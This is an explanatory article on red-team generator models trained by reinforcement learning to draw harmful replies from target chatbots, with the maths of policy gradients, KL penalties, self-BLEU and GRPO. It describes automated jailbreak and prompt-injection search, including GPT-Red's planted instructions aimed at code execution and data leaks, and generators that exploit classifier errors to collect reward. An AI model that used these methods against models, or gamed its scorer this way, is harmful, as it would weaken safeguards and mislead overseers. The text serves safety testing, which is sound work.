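# Red-team language models trained by reinforcement learning against safety classifiers

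## Generator, target and classifier in one training loop

Red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails before someone hostile does. The term comes from military and computer-security exercises. Red teaming a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, means sending it prompts that might draw out an insult, a stranger's phone number or instructions the developer has forbidden it to give, and then reading its responses. At first people did this by hand.

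A red-team generator is a language model that writes prompts, called attacks, to make another model, the target, misbehave. Reinforcement learning trains the generator by scoring the results of its attacks and adjusting it until they often succeed. Because people cannot read every reply, a third model, the classifier, does the scoring. Its developers have trained it to tell harmful text from harmless. The attack success rate is the share of attacks whose replies the classifier marks as harmful.

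Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced this arrangement at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, because paying people to write attacks limits the number and variety of attacks. Paid human adversaries had written 2,598 conversation-opening questions for a public dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. A generator with no special training, working from a one-line prompt, wrote 500,000, and the classifier marked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive. The rate for the human-written questions was higher, at 11.7%, but all three generators that the team then trained by reinforcement learning exceeded it. The generated questions also covered topics that the human ones had not. Of the 100 noun phrases in the generated questions that frequently led to offensive replies, 35 never occur in the human-written text.

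Automation also helps because skilled testers are scarcest in languages other than English, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as examples. Manual testing is hard to repeat for each new version of a model, and it covers only a small share of the possible prompts, which *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as a reason for automated search. Models now also browse websites, read email and edit code, and OpenAI researchers told MIT Technology Review that the risk surface grows with each such use (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026). In response, OpenAI built GPT-Red, a generator that learns to plant hostile instructions in text another model will read. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time on scenarios from outside its training set, while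 human testers succeeded on a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). People are still needed, because an optimiser aimed at a fixed list of harms will search that list more thoroughly than they can but cannot notice harms missing from it, as *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues.

### One turn of the loop

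Suppose, to keep the example harmless, that the target's developer has forbidden it to give out a recipe for chocolate cake.

The generator begins by writing an attack, which might be a polite request from someone planning a birthday party. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities set by its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The probability of the whole attack is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the generator has a definite probability, nearly always tiny, for every attack it could write. In reinforcement learning, this full set of probabilities is called a policy.

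The target replies to the request, and it samples its words too, so the same attack may be refused on one try and answered on the next. The classifier then scores the exchange, and that score is the reward. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic. A coarser scale can also work, as in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), where the reward takes only three values, with a high one for a well-formed attack that succeeds.

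The training software then changes the generator's weights slightly, so that attacks with good scores become more probable and attacks with bad scores less so. The loop starts again with the changed generator. It can be short. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) attacked the safeguards of a financial-services system in 50 rounds, with twelve attempts at each of four goals per round. That makes 2,400 attacks in total, but the updates used fewer because the software first removed near-duplicates.

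### From a score to a change in the weights

In symbols, let $x$ be an attack, $y$ a reply and $r(x,y)$ the classifier's score. Write $\theta$ for the generator's weights, $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability that the generator writes $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the target answers $x$ with $y$. The plain objective is the expected score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right]$$

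The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws, first of attacks and then of replies. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective this way and freezes both the target and the classifier, so training updates only the generator's weights. The formula doesn't reward variety or natural language, so its best solution is a generator that writes its top-scoring attack every time. This is why trained generators start to produce a narrower range of attacks. Most trainers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for drifting away from the text an ordinary language model would write.

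Getting from the score back to the weights takes some care. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the final error. Here the path from weight to score runs through a random choice of words and then through two other models, whose insides may be out of reach. Policy-gradient methods avoid the obstacle with a line of calculus. Write $R(x)$ for the average score of attack $x$ over the target's possible replies. Then $J$ is the sum of $p_\theta(x)\,R(x)$ over all attacks, and only the factor $p_\theta(x)$ depends on $\theta$. Because the gradient of $\log p$ equals the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$,

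$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x R(x)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\, R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) \,\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make attack $x$ more likely. It depends only on the generator, so whoever trains the generator can calculate it. The score is only a multiplier, so each update samples some attacks, multiplies each one's gradient by its score, and moves the weights along the average. This is the REINFORCE rule, and the more complex algorithms used in this field (A2C, PPO, GRPO) are refinements of it.

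One refinement matters for everything that follows. If all scores are positive, the plain rule pushes towards every attack in the batch, good and bad alike. Trainers therefore subtract an average and use the difference, which they call the advantage. Liu and colleagues compare each attack with the others written for the same goal:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take four attempts at the cake recipe that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.34 and each of the others about −0.45. The update makes the first more probable and the rest less. Had all four scored 0.1, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the group; Liu and colleagues discard such groups. A target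 that refuses everything, under a classifier that gives every refusal the same score, is a blank wall. This is one reason to prefer a graded score to a yes or no, and to begin with a generator that already succeeds now and then. Perez and colleagues started their reinforcement learning from a model that they had first fine-tuned on successful attacks.

The gradient formula averages over attacks written by the current generator, so training needs samples from that generator, which is called on-policy sampling. After each update, earlier attacks no longer match the generator's distribution. Liu and colleagues therefore use each batch once and then sample afresh. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes several steps per batch by weighting each token with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and caps the ratio to limit how far each step moves the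 generator. Off-policy methods, which can learn from a store of earlier attacks, need a different objective.

On-policy sampling also limits what the search can find. An attack that the generator would write once in a billion tries might score a perfect 1, but it will almost certainly never appear in a batch of 48, so it won't affect training. The search therefore starts from what the generator already tends to write and spreads outward.

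### What reaches the generator and what the classifier reads

The update uses only the attacks, their probabilities under the generator, and the scores, so it doesn't need the weights of the target or classifier, or gradients through them. Perez and colleagues designed the method this way so that it would work with almost any target and any scorer, including a few lines of ordinary code. In Liu and colleagues' system, a separate service queries the target, collects the scores, and sends the finished batch to the trainer, which never calls the target or the classifier. A generator can therefore learn to attack a commercial model through its public interface. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained theirs against OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

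Some generators receive a little more than scores. In the multi-message attacks of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the generator reads the target's earlier replies before writing its next message, but it isn't told why a reply received its score.

The classifier normally judges the target's reply, though it may also read the attack for context. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the preceding dialogue had poor accuracy, and trained one that takes it into account. If the classifier judged the attack instead of the reply, a generator could get the highest score by being offensive itself, whatever the target did. Judging the reply also rewards innocent questions that draw harmful replies, which matters because ordinary users ask innocent questions.

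Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the target's response, the generator receives no direct feedback on its own text. They add a second score for whether the prompt sticks to the goal and makes sense. Without such a score, a nonsensical prompt earns the same reward as a coherent one if the target's responses to both get the same score.

### Two routes to a high score

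The loop contains two learned systems besides the generator, the target and the classifier, and either can fail. When the classifier returns 0.9, the target may have produced an unsafe response, or the classifier may have misjudged a safe one. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the generator's update is the same in both.

A small piece of algebra makes this exact. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if a careful human reviewer would call the reply harmful and 0 if not. Then

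$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h\,\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\,r - h\,\right]$$

The developer wants the generator to raise the first term on the right, which measures real failures of the target. The remaining term is the classifier's error. Training raises the sum of the two terms, so it rewards an increase in error exactly as much as an equal increase in real failures. If error is easier to increase, training will favor it.

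The classifier makes two kinds of error, one of which is the false positive, where it marks harmless text as harmful. When Perez and colleagues checked whether their chatbot leaked American Social Security numbers, their detector, a fixed text pattern, flagged any string of the right shape, including obvious dummies such as 123-45-6789. Learned classifiers can make the same sort of mistake in more ways. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, the attack's goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe, the reply gives somebody's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a success. Disclosing a phone number may well be a fault, but the result is still a false positive for this goal.

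A false negative is harmful text that the classifier marks as harmless. For example, the target might apologise, say it cannot share recipes, and then list the flour, the cocoa and the oven temperature. A classifier that gives too much weight to the apology would score this reply as a refusal, even though it contains the recipe.

A false positive from the classifier rewards the generator, which then produces more of the same and fills the log with false successes. A false negative gives no reward for a real failure of the target, so the update steers the generator away from it and the failure goes unrecorded. Perez and colleagues considered false negatives worse for this reason, and noted that lowering the threshold for "harmful" reduces them but increases false positives. Where false positives are common, they advised treating the outputs the classifier flags as candidates for people or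 other classifiers to confirm.

A well-defended target rarely fails, so most of the attacks that even a decent classifier counts as successful can be false positives. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the target's replies are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 6.7% of all replies, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies will be harmless.

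Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse than this arithmetic suggests, because the 5% is an average over text usually collected before training, and the generator may write very different text. If the classifier errs on 5% of ordinary exchanges but on most exchanges of some odd type, and the generator finds that type, it will make up a growing share of the batch. Kwon and colleagues describe one such type: toxicity classifiers score gibberish at around 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough to pull a generator towards nonsense when real successes are hard to find. Classifier errors can also earn full reward. When one of Liu's co-authors reviewed 274 suspicious successes by hand, all of them proved false.

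A second model's judgment helps only if it is independent. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both as the target and as the judge that supplied the training reward, so a blind spot in the model could plausibly affect both roles. They measured final attack success with a separate classifier. Human reviewers remain the standard for text that depends on culture or idiom, but the loop was built to avoid the expense of using them.

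Reinforcement learning trains the generator to maximise a learned score, which both real failures of the target and errors of the classifier raise. Generators have found many of each in training. Which kind a generator finds first, and how long it keeps exploiting that kind, depends on where it starts, how the reward treats unusual text, and how much each discovery keeps it from finding others.

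## The classifier's reward and the penalty for unusual text

In the first reinforcement-learning experiment of this kind, Perez and colleagues trained three generators that differed only in the strength of their KL penalty. The generator with the weakest penalty was the most successful and the most repetitive. A short calculation explains much of this pattern. It gives the exact mix of attacks that an ideally trained generator would write for any reward and penalty strength, and small changes in either can change that mix greatly.

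### The 2022 experiment

The target was Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. It acted as a chatbot only because it was continuing a conversation that began with a hand-written prompt describing a polite and respectful assistant. The generator was also Gopher, with a different prompt. Perez and colleagues considered this an advantage because they expected a model to raise many of the subjects it handles badly.

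The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations to estimate the probability that a reply is offensive. With a cut-off probability of one half, it matched the dataset's human labels 84.5% of the time.

Before fine-tuning the generator, the team gave it a one-line prompt, the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and cut each output after its first question mark. They then fine-tuned it on nine-tenths of the 18,444 successful questions, in a single pass to preserve variety. Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty, so "unusual" text here means text that a model already inclined towards provocative questions would seldom write.

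The team trained the model with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which also trains a second component, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. To save memory, the team kept 64 of the model's 80 layers fixed.

With $r$ as the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, the reward was

$$R = -\log(1 - r)$$

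The reward rises as $1-r$, the probability that the reply is harmless, approaches zero. It is about 0.1 when $r$ is 0.1, 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9, and 4.6 when $r$ is 0.99. An output without a question mark earned −3. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4 in the training loss, and the A2C part had a weight of one minus that value.

### Measuring variety with self-BLEU

A generator that produces the same successful question half a million times has a high attack success rate but is nearly useless, so Perez and colleagues also measured variety. They used self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues proposed in *Texygen* (2018) to detect text generators that repeat themselves. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that compares a text with reference texts by counting the word sequences they share.

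Take "Could you share a chocolate cake recipe?" and "Could you share a carrot cake recipe?". Six of the seven words in the first question also occur in the second, as do four of its six two-word sequences, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.49, or 49 on the scale of 0 to 100 that many papers use. (It also lowers the score of a text shorter than its reference, which doesn't matter here.) Self-BLEU scores every text in a collection against the others and averages the results. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes this for a collection $S$ as

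$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}\left(s,\; S \setminus \{s\}\right)$$

where $S \setminus \{s\}$ is the collection without the text $s$. A higher score means less variety.

The measure detects shared wording but not shared ideas, which is a weakness for red teaming. "How do I bake something with cocoa?" has no word in common with the first cake question, yet it asks for much the same thing. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this with a generator that scored a moderate 0.42. When they read its attacks, almost all of them asked for help with a thriller or crime novel. *Evaluation of Text Generation*, a 2020 survey, also notes reports that self-BLEU can miss mode collapse.

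The score also depends on the size of the comparison set, since a question is more likely to have a near-copy among 1,000 others than among ten. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) criticizes *Texygen* for not making clear how many sentences it used. Perez and colleagues took each question's highest BLEU against a sample of 1,000. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but scores within one paper still show which generator repeats itself more.

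### Results at three strengths of penalty

Perez and colleagues compared 2,598 questions from each method with the same number written by people:

| Source of the questions | Replies marked offensive | Questions marked offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Untrained, with five examples in its prompt | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
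| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate. Most of the loss in variety occurred between 0.4 and 0.35. Variety also fell on measures other than self-BLEU. For example, the share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 60.5% at 0.4 to 33.3% at 0.35 and 23.3% at 0.3.

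At weight 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot often answered with something like spying on people. The untrained generator's successful questions already included a group about acting without consequences, some of them about invisibility, and reinforcement learning turned invisibility from one theme among many into the main one.

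At weight 0.4, the generator was about as successful and as varied as people were, though the human questions were far more often offensive themselves. By the shares that Perez and colleagues report, inoffensive questions from one of the three trained generators drew offensive replies about 10% of the time, against 5% for inoffensive human questions and 3% for those of the untrained generator. The comparison somewhat favours the trained generator, which had practised on this chatbot, while the people had written their questions for others.

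A 7-billion-parameter generator, one-fortieth the size of the one trained by reinforcement learning, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time without further training. Its prompt contained five earlier questions, almost always the ones with the highest classifier scores. It nearly matched the success rate of the generator trained with a penalty weight of 0.4, and its questions were much more varied (self-BLEU 33.7), though 36.1% of them were offensive. Generators trained with lower penalties succeeded far more often than any prompting method in the experiment.

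The team used reinforcement learning only for offensive language. For other harms, they prompted the generator without reinforcement learning and replaced the classifier with simple rules. A search of the chatbot's replies found 1,709 cases of 13 consecutive words copied from the training data, and a pattern for phone numbers matched 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

### A replication with small models

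Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with public models. Their generator was GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, and their target was the chatbot BlenderBot. They used PPO, which limits the size of each update, tripled the reward to $-3\log(1-r)$, and kept a KL penalty.

The researchers ran the reinforcement learning from two starting points. One model had learned from the untrained generator's successes, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate only from 3.71% to 4.15%. The other had learned from questions that a generator wrote after seeing successful examples, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 42.05% to 68.91%. The reward was the same in both runs, so the starting point accounts for most of the difference between the results.

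In the more successful run, 83% of the attacks contained the same sexual word, which Srivastava and colleagues traced to the examples behind the starting model. Self-BLEU rose only modestly, from 50.96 to 59.48, even though most of the attacks shared that word. The attacks still drew offensive replies from two other chatbots, 74.49% and 44.90% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that small models follow similar trends to Gopher, but noted that such a narrow generator is of little use for finding other kinds of failure, such as racial prejudice.

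### The ideal generator under a KL penalty

The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write $p(x)$ for the generator's probability of writing attack $x$ and $p_0(x)$ for the reference model's. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The penalty increases when the generator writes an attack more often than the reference model would. A strange attack adds nothing to the penalty if the generator writes it as rarely as the reference model does. A generator that always wrote the same attack $x$ would have a divergence of $\log(1/p_0(x))$, which is larger the less likely the reference model is to write $x$. The penalty therefore discourages both gibberish and repetition.

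Training maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x) R(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference, and $R(x)$ is the average reward of attack $x$. If the penalty has weight $w$ and the reward has weight $1-w$, dividing by $1-w$ gives $\beta = w/(1-w)$. The three weights in the 2022 experiment correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67.

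This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each attack's reference probability by $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, \exp\left(R(x)/\beta\right)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, \exp\left(R(x)/\beta\right)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no generator can do better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$R(x) = \beta \log p^*(x) - \beta \log p_0(x) + \beta \log Z$$

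Putting this into $J(p)$ cancels the terms with $p_0$ and leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best generator is therefore $p^*$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Because the formula multiplies by $p_0(x)$, an attack that the reference model could never write has zero probability however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the solution concentrates on the highest-scoring attacks that the reference model can write.

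The formula gives an ideal distribution, $p^*$, which a real generator can only approach by sampling. With the batches of 16 that Perez and colleagues used, an attack with probability 0.001 appears in about one batch in sixty. A network with four-fifths of its layers fixed may also be unable to represent $p^*$, and training may stop early. The team also rescaled the critic's outputs during training, so the effective strength of the penalty may have differed from $w/(1-w)$. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from reaching it, since either can go wrong.

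### A worked example

Suppose a generator can write two families of successful attack, each a group of questions on one theme whose replies all get the same classifier score. The reference model writes family A one time in a thousand, and the replies score 0.99. It writes family B one time in a hundred, and the replies score 0.9. Replies to all other questions score 0.03. The numbers are invented, but the reward is the one from 2022.

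At weight 0.3, the rewards of 4.61, 2.30 and 0.03 become multipliers of about 46,400 for family A, 215 for family B and 1.07 for the rest. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 46.4, 2.15 and 1.06, which add up to 49.6, so family A's share of the output is 46.4/49.6, or 93.5%. At weight 0.4, the multipliers are only 1,000, 32 and 1.05, and family A's share is 42.5%.

| | Reference model | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.35 | Weight 0.3 |
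|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A ($r = 0.99$) | 0.1% | 42.5% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| Family B ($r = 0.9$) | 1% | 13.4% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| Everything else ($r = 0.03$) | 98.9% | 44.0% | 15.1% | 2.1% |

Family B's share of the output shrinks as the penalty weakens, despite its very good score of 90%, because A's multiplier grows much faster than B's. The questions within A keep the proportions they had in the reference model because they all have the same multiplier. The ideal generator would therefore vary its wording around one theme, much as the real one did with invisibility.

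A modest change in the penalty weight determines whether the generator has a real reason to keep any variety. At weight 0.3, a generator that wrote only family A would score 1.64 after the penalty, while the ideal mix scores 1.67, so the objective does little to prevent complete collapse. At weight 0.4, writing only A would score zero, compared with 0.06 for the untrained reference model and 0.57 for the ideal mix.

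### Why a certain classifier pays so much more

In the example, the classifier gives B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.99. The difference is small, but because the reward is logarithmic, moving from B's probable success to A's near-certain one adds 2.30 to the reward. That is slightly more than the 2.27 added by going from a likely failure at 0.03 to 0.9.

Putting the reward into the ideal solution makes this plain:

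$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\,(1 - r)^{-1/\beta}$$

Each tenfold drop in the probability of harmlessness increases the attack's multiplier by a factor of 215 at weight 0.3 and 32 at weight 0.4, and the multiplier has no upper limit. At weight 0.3, a third family that the reference model wrote only once in 100,000 times would outweigh A by more than two to one if the classifier gave its replies a 0.999 probability of being harmful.

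If the reward were $r$ itself, then at weight 0.3 B would make up 7.1% of the output, A 0.9%, and ordinary questions the remaining 92%. A would overtake B only if $\beta$ fell below 0.04, and by then almost no ordinary questions would remain. The plain score $r$ mainly separates successes from failures, while the logarithmic reward also ranks the successes by how certain the classifier is.

The reward depends on how certain the classifier is that a reply is offensive, not on how offensive the reply is. A mild insult in familiar words may score 0.99 and a far nastier reply in unfamiliar words only 0.9, so the reward would favour the mild insult. It would favour a harmless reply even more if the classifier were wrongly certain about it. The classifier disagrees with human labels on 15.5% of its own dataset, so there is little reason to trust the difference between 0.99 and 0.999. Raising the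 penalty for unusual text limits these problems but also holds back real discoveries. Researchers have since compared a higher penalty and a higher sampling temperature with rewards given directly for novelty.

### Classifiers and update rules in 2025 and 2026

The success rates from 2022 and 2023 are out of date because they describe chatbots from 2020 and 2021 and classifiers trained to detect offensive language. Recent target models refuse many requests, and recent generators are trained for goals well beyond provoking insults, so the scoring has changed too.

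Many trainers now prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate each reply from 0 to 10 on three questions: how well it matches the attack's goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The reward is $a(c+d)/200$, which runs from 0 to 1. An irrelevant reply scores 0 however harmful it is, but a relevant, detailed and harmless one can score 0.5. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* adapts the classifier to each goal, so that one generator can train on many goals. Others, such as Yun and colleagues, still use a classifier that outputs a single probability.

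Some rewards now depend on the target's actions as well as its text. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave each training scenario for OpenAI's generator its own reward. The goals include making the target run untrusted code or send simulated private data to an outsider. It is easier to verify that a target deleted a folder than that it wrote in an offensive tone, though these systems also use language-model judges.

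Many recent trainers also use GRPO instead of A2C, so they calculate advantages within a group of attacks rather than with a critic. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the original scale of the reward. If the small constant in the denominator is negligible, an attack that scores 0.9 beside three at 0.1 gets an advantage of +1.73, and so does one that scores 0.99 beside three at 0.9. Once a generator succeeds regularly, a reward with a ceiling can therefore still push it strongly towards scores near certainty. Liu and colleagues add a constant of 0.1, which shrinks the second advantage to about 0.49.

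Rescaling also means that the coefficient on the KL penalty no longer has the simple meaning it has in the ideal solution. Bullwinkel and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the generator, but this weights the penalty against standardised advantages, not the raw reward, so the value isn't comparable with the 0.43 to 0.67 of 2022. With this setup, the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter generator on held-out goals against GPT-4.1 rose from 23.3% to 79.1%, using one message per attack.

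In other kinds of language-model training, some researchers have dropped the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies that improved performance with $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the reward to maximise. A red-team generator trained that way would need some other restraint to keep its attacks readable and realistic. The −3 that Perez and colleagues gave for a missing question mark was a crude restraint of this kind. Wallace and colleagues use software and language models to check, for example, that an attack fits the expected format and length, and an invalid attack earns zero even if it would have worked on the target.

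## Why training narrows the generator to a few attacks

Under a KL penalty, the ideal generator favours the attacks that the classifier scores highest, but it keeps the reference model's proportions among attacks with equal scores. In practice, generators narrow to a few attacks even when every success earns the same reward, because they learn only from attacks they generate themselves.

### How an early success crowds out the others

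If the reward is 1 when the classifier marks a reply as harmful and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty, the average reward is the attack success rate. A generator that repeats one successful attack scores 100%, and so does a generator that divides its output among a thousand different successful attacks. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove the general case for mathematical reasoning, where a problem can have several correct solutions. Once all of a model's answers are correct, the objective has the same value however the model divides probability among them.

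Which of these equally good generators training produces therefore depends on the course it takes. When an attack succeeds early, training makes the generator slightly more likely to write it again. More of the successes in the next batch are then copies or close variants of that attack, and each one raises its probability further.

A small calculation shows how far this goes. Let the generator choose among three options. It writes attacks from family A 2% of the time and from family B 1% of the time, and both always succeed. Everything else always fails. Each option $i$ has one adjustable number $\theta_i$, and its probability is $p_i = e^{\theta_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\theta}$ over the three options. (A language model chooses its next token by the same rule.) If training follows the exact gradient of the success rate $J$, the number for each successful option grows at the rate

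$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(1 - J)$$

A's number grows twice as fast as B's at the start because A is twice as probable. The same equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^{-\theta_i} = -e^{-\theta_i}\,p_i\,(1-J) = -\frac{1-J}{Z}$$

The right-hand side is the same for A and B, so the gap between $e^{-\theta_B}$ and $e^{-\theta_A}$ stays constant. As $\theta_A$ grows without limit, $e^{-\theta_A}$ approaches zero and $e^{-\theta_B}$ approaches the size of the gap, so A's share of the output approaches 100%.

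| Success rate | 3% (start) | 19% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2.0% | 14.9% | 73.7% | 97.1% |
| Family B | 1.0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Attacks from A for each one from B | 2 | 3.5 | 11 | 51 |

B works as well as A throughout, and the calculation involves no randomness. B's share grows at first, so a developer who looked only at early training would see both families gaining. A KL penalty would pull the ratio back towards the original 2 to 1.

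In practice, training draws random samples, so chance adds to the imbalance. Lochab and colleagues tested GRPO on a simple model that chose from a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. When one correct output was more probable at the start, the model concentrated on it. When all had equal probability, the model still collapsed onto one, whichever happened to appear most often in the samples.

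Rare successful attacks drop out during training. An attack with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 samples. When it doesn't appear, it receives no reward and loses probability as other attacks gain. Lochab and colleagues call this pruning irreversible, though their proof treats each strategy as a separate entry with its own probability. In a language model, all attacks share the same weights, so training on one can also raise or lower the probability of others.

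*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same loss of variety in a small network that learned to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Its paths became less varied throughout training, even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. The paper also proves that with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, a plain policy-gradient step is identical to ordinary supervised training on the correct paths the network has just produced. A red-team generator trained this way would imitate its own recent successful attacks. In the path-finding experiments, a KL penalty preserved some variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

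Subtracting an average from the reward slows the cycle. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves this for a related method, the natural policy gradient. Without the subtraction, training can get permanently stuck on a worse action, because sampling it repeatedly pushes its probability towards 1 exponentially fast. Subtracting the average makes the gain from repeating an action shrink as the average approaches that action's reward, so the policy eventually samples every other action too.

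This guarantee is of limited use for red teaming, because it ensures only that training finds the best action, and a red team wants many good ones. Finding the best action can also take very long. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 actions, very noisy rewards and a deliberately bad starting point, the model needed about 8 million updates to switch from an action worth 0.95 to one worth 0.97. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) identifies on-policy sampling as a root cause of such early commitment and suggests sampling from a different distribution that gives every action a reasonable chance.

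### The group-relative update in numbers

If one attack succeeds in a group of 16 with the same goal, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. GRPO therefore gives the successful attack an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.9, and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1.

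For $k$ successes in a group of $G$, the formula of Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, simplifies to

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.242 |
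| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.242 |
| 0 or 16 | none | 0 | 0 |

When all 16 attacks in a group succeed, each also gets zero. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average direction that makes its successes more probable and the average direction that makes its failures more probable. A group with one success therefore has about half the weight of an evenly split group, but that one attack sets the direction in which the group moves the generator. Most attacks fail early in training, so a few lucky ones strongly influence where the generator goes.

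GRPO gives every success in a group the same advantage, whatever kind of attack it is. Suppose six of the 16 attacks obtain the cake recipe, five by asking for it as part of a story and one by asking for a translation. Each gets an advantage of +1.29, so the story attacks together get five times as much reinforcement as the translation. A bonus for differing from the rest of the group would help less than its size suggests, because *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's mean cancels more than half of such a bonus.

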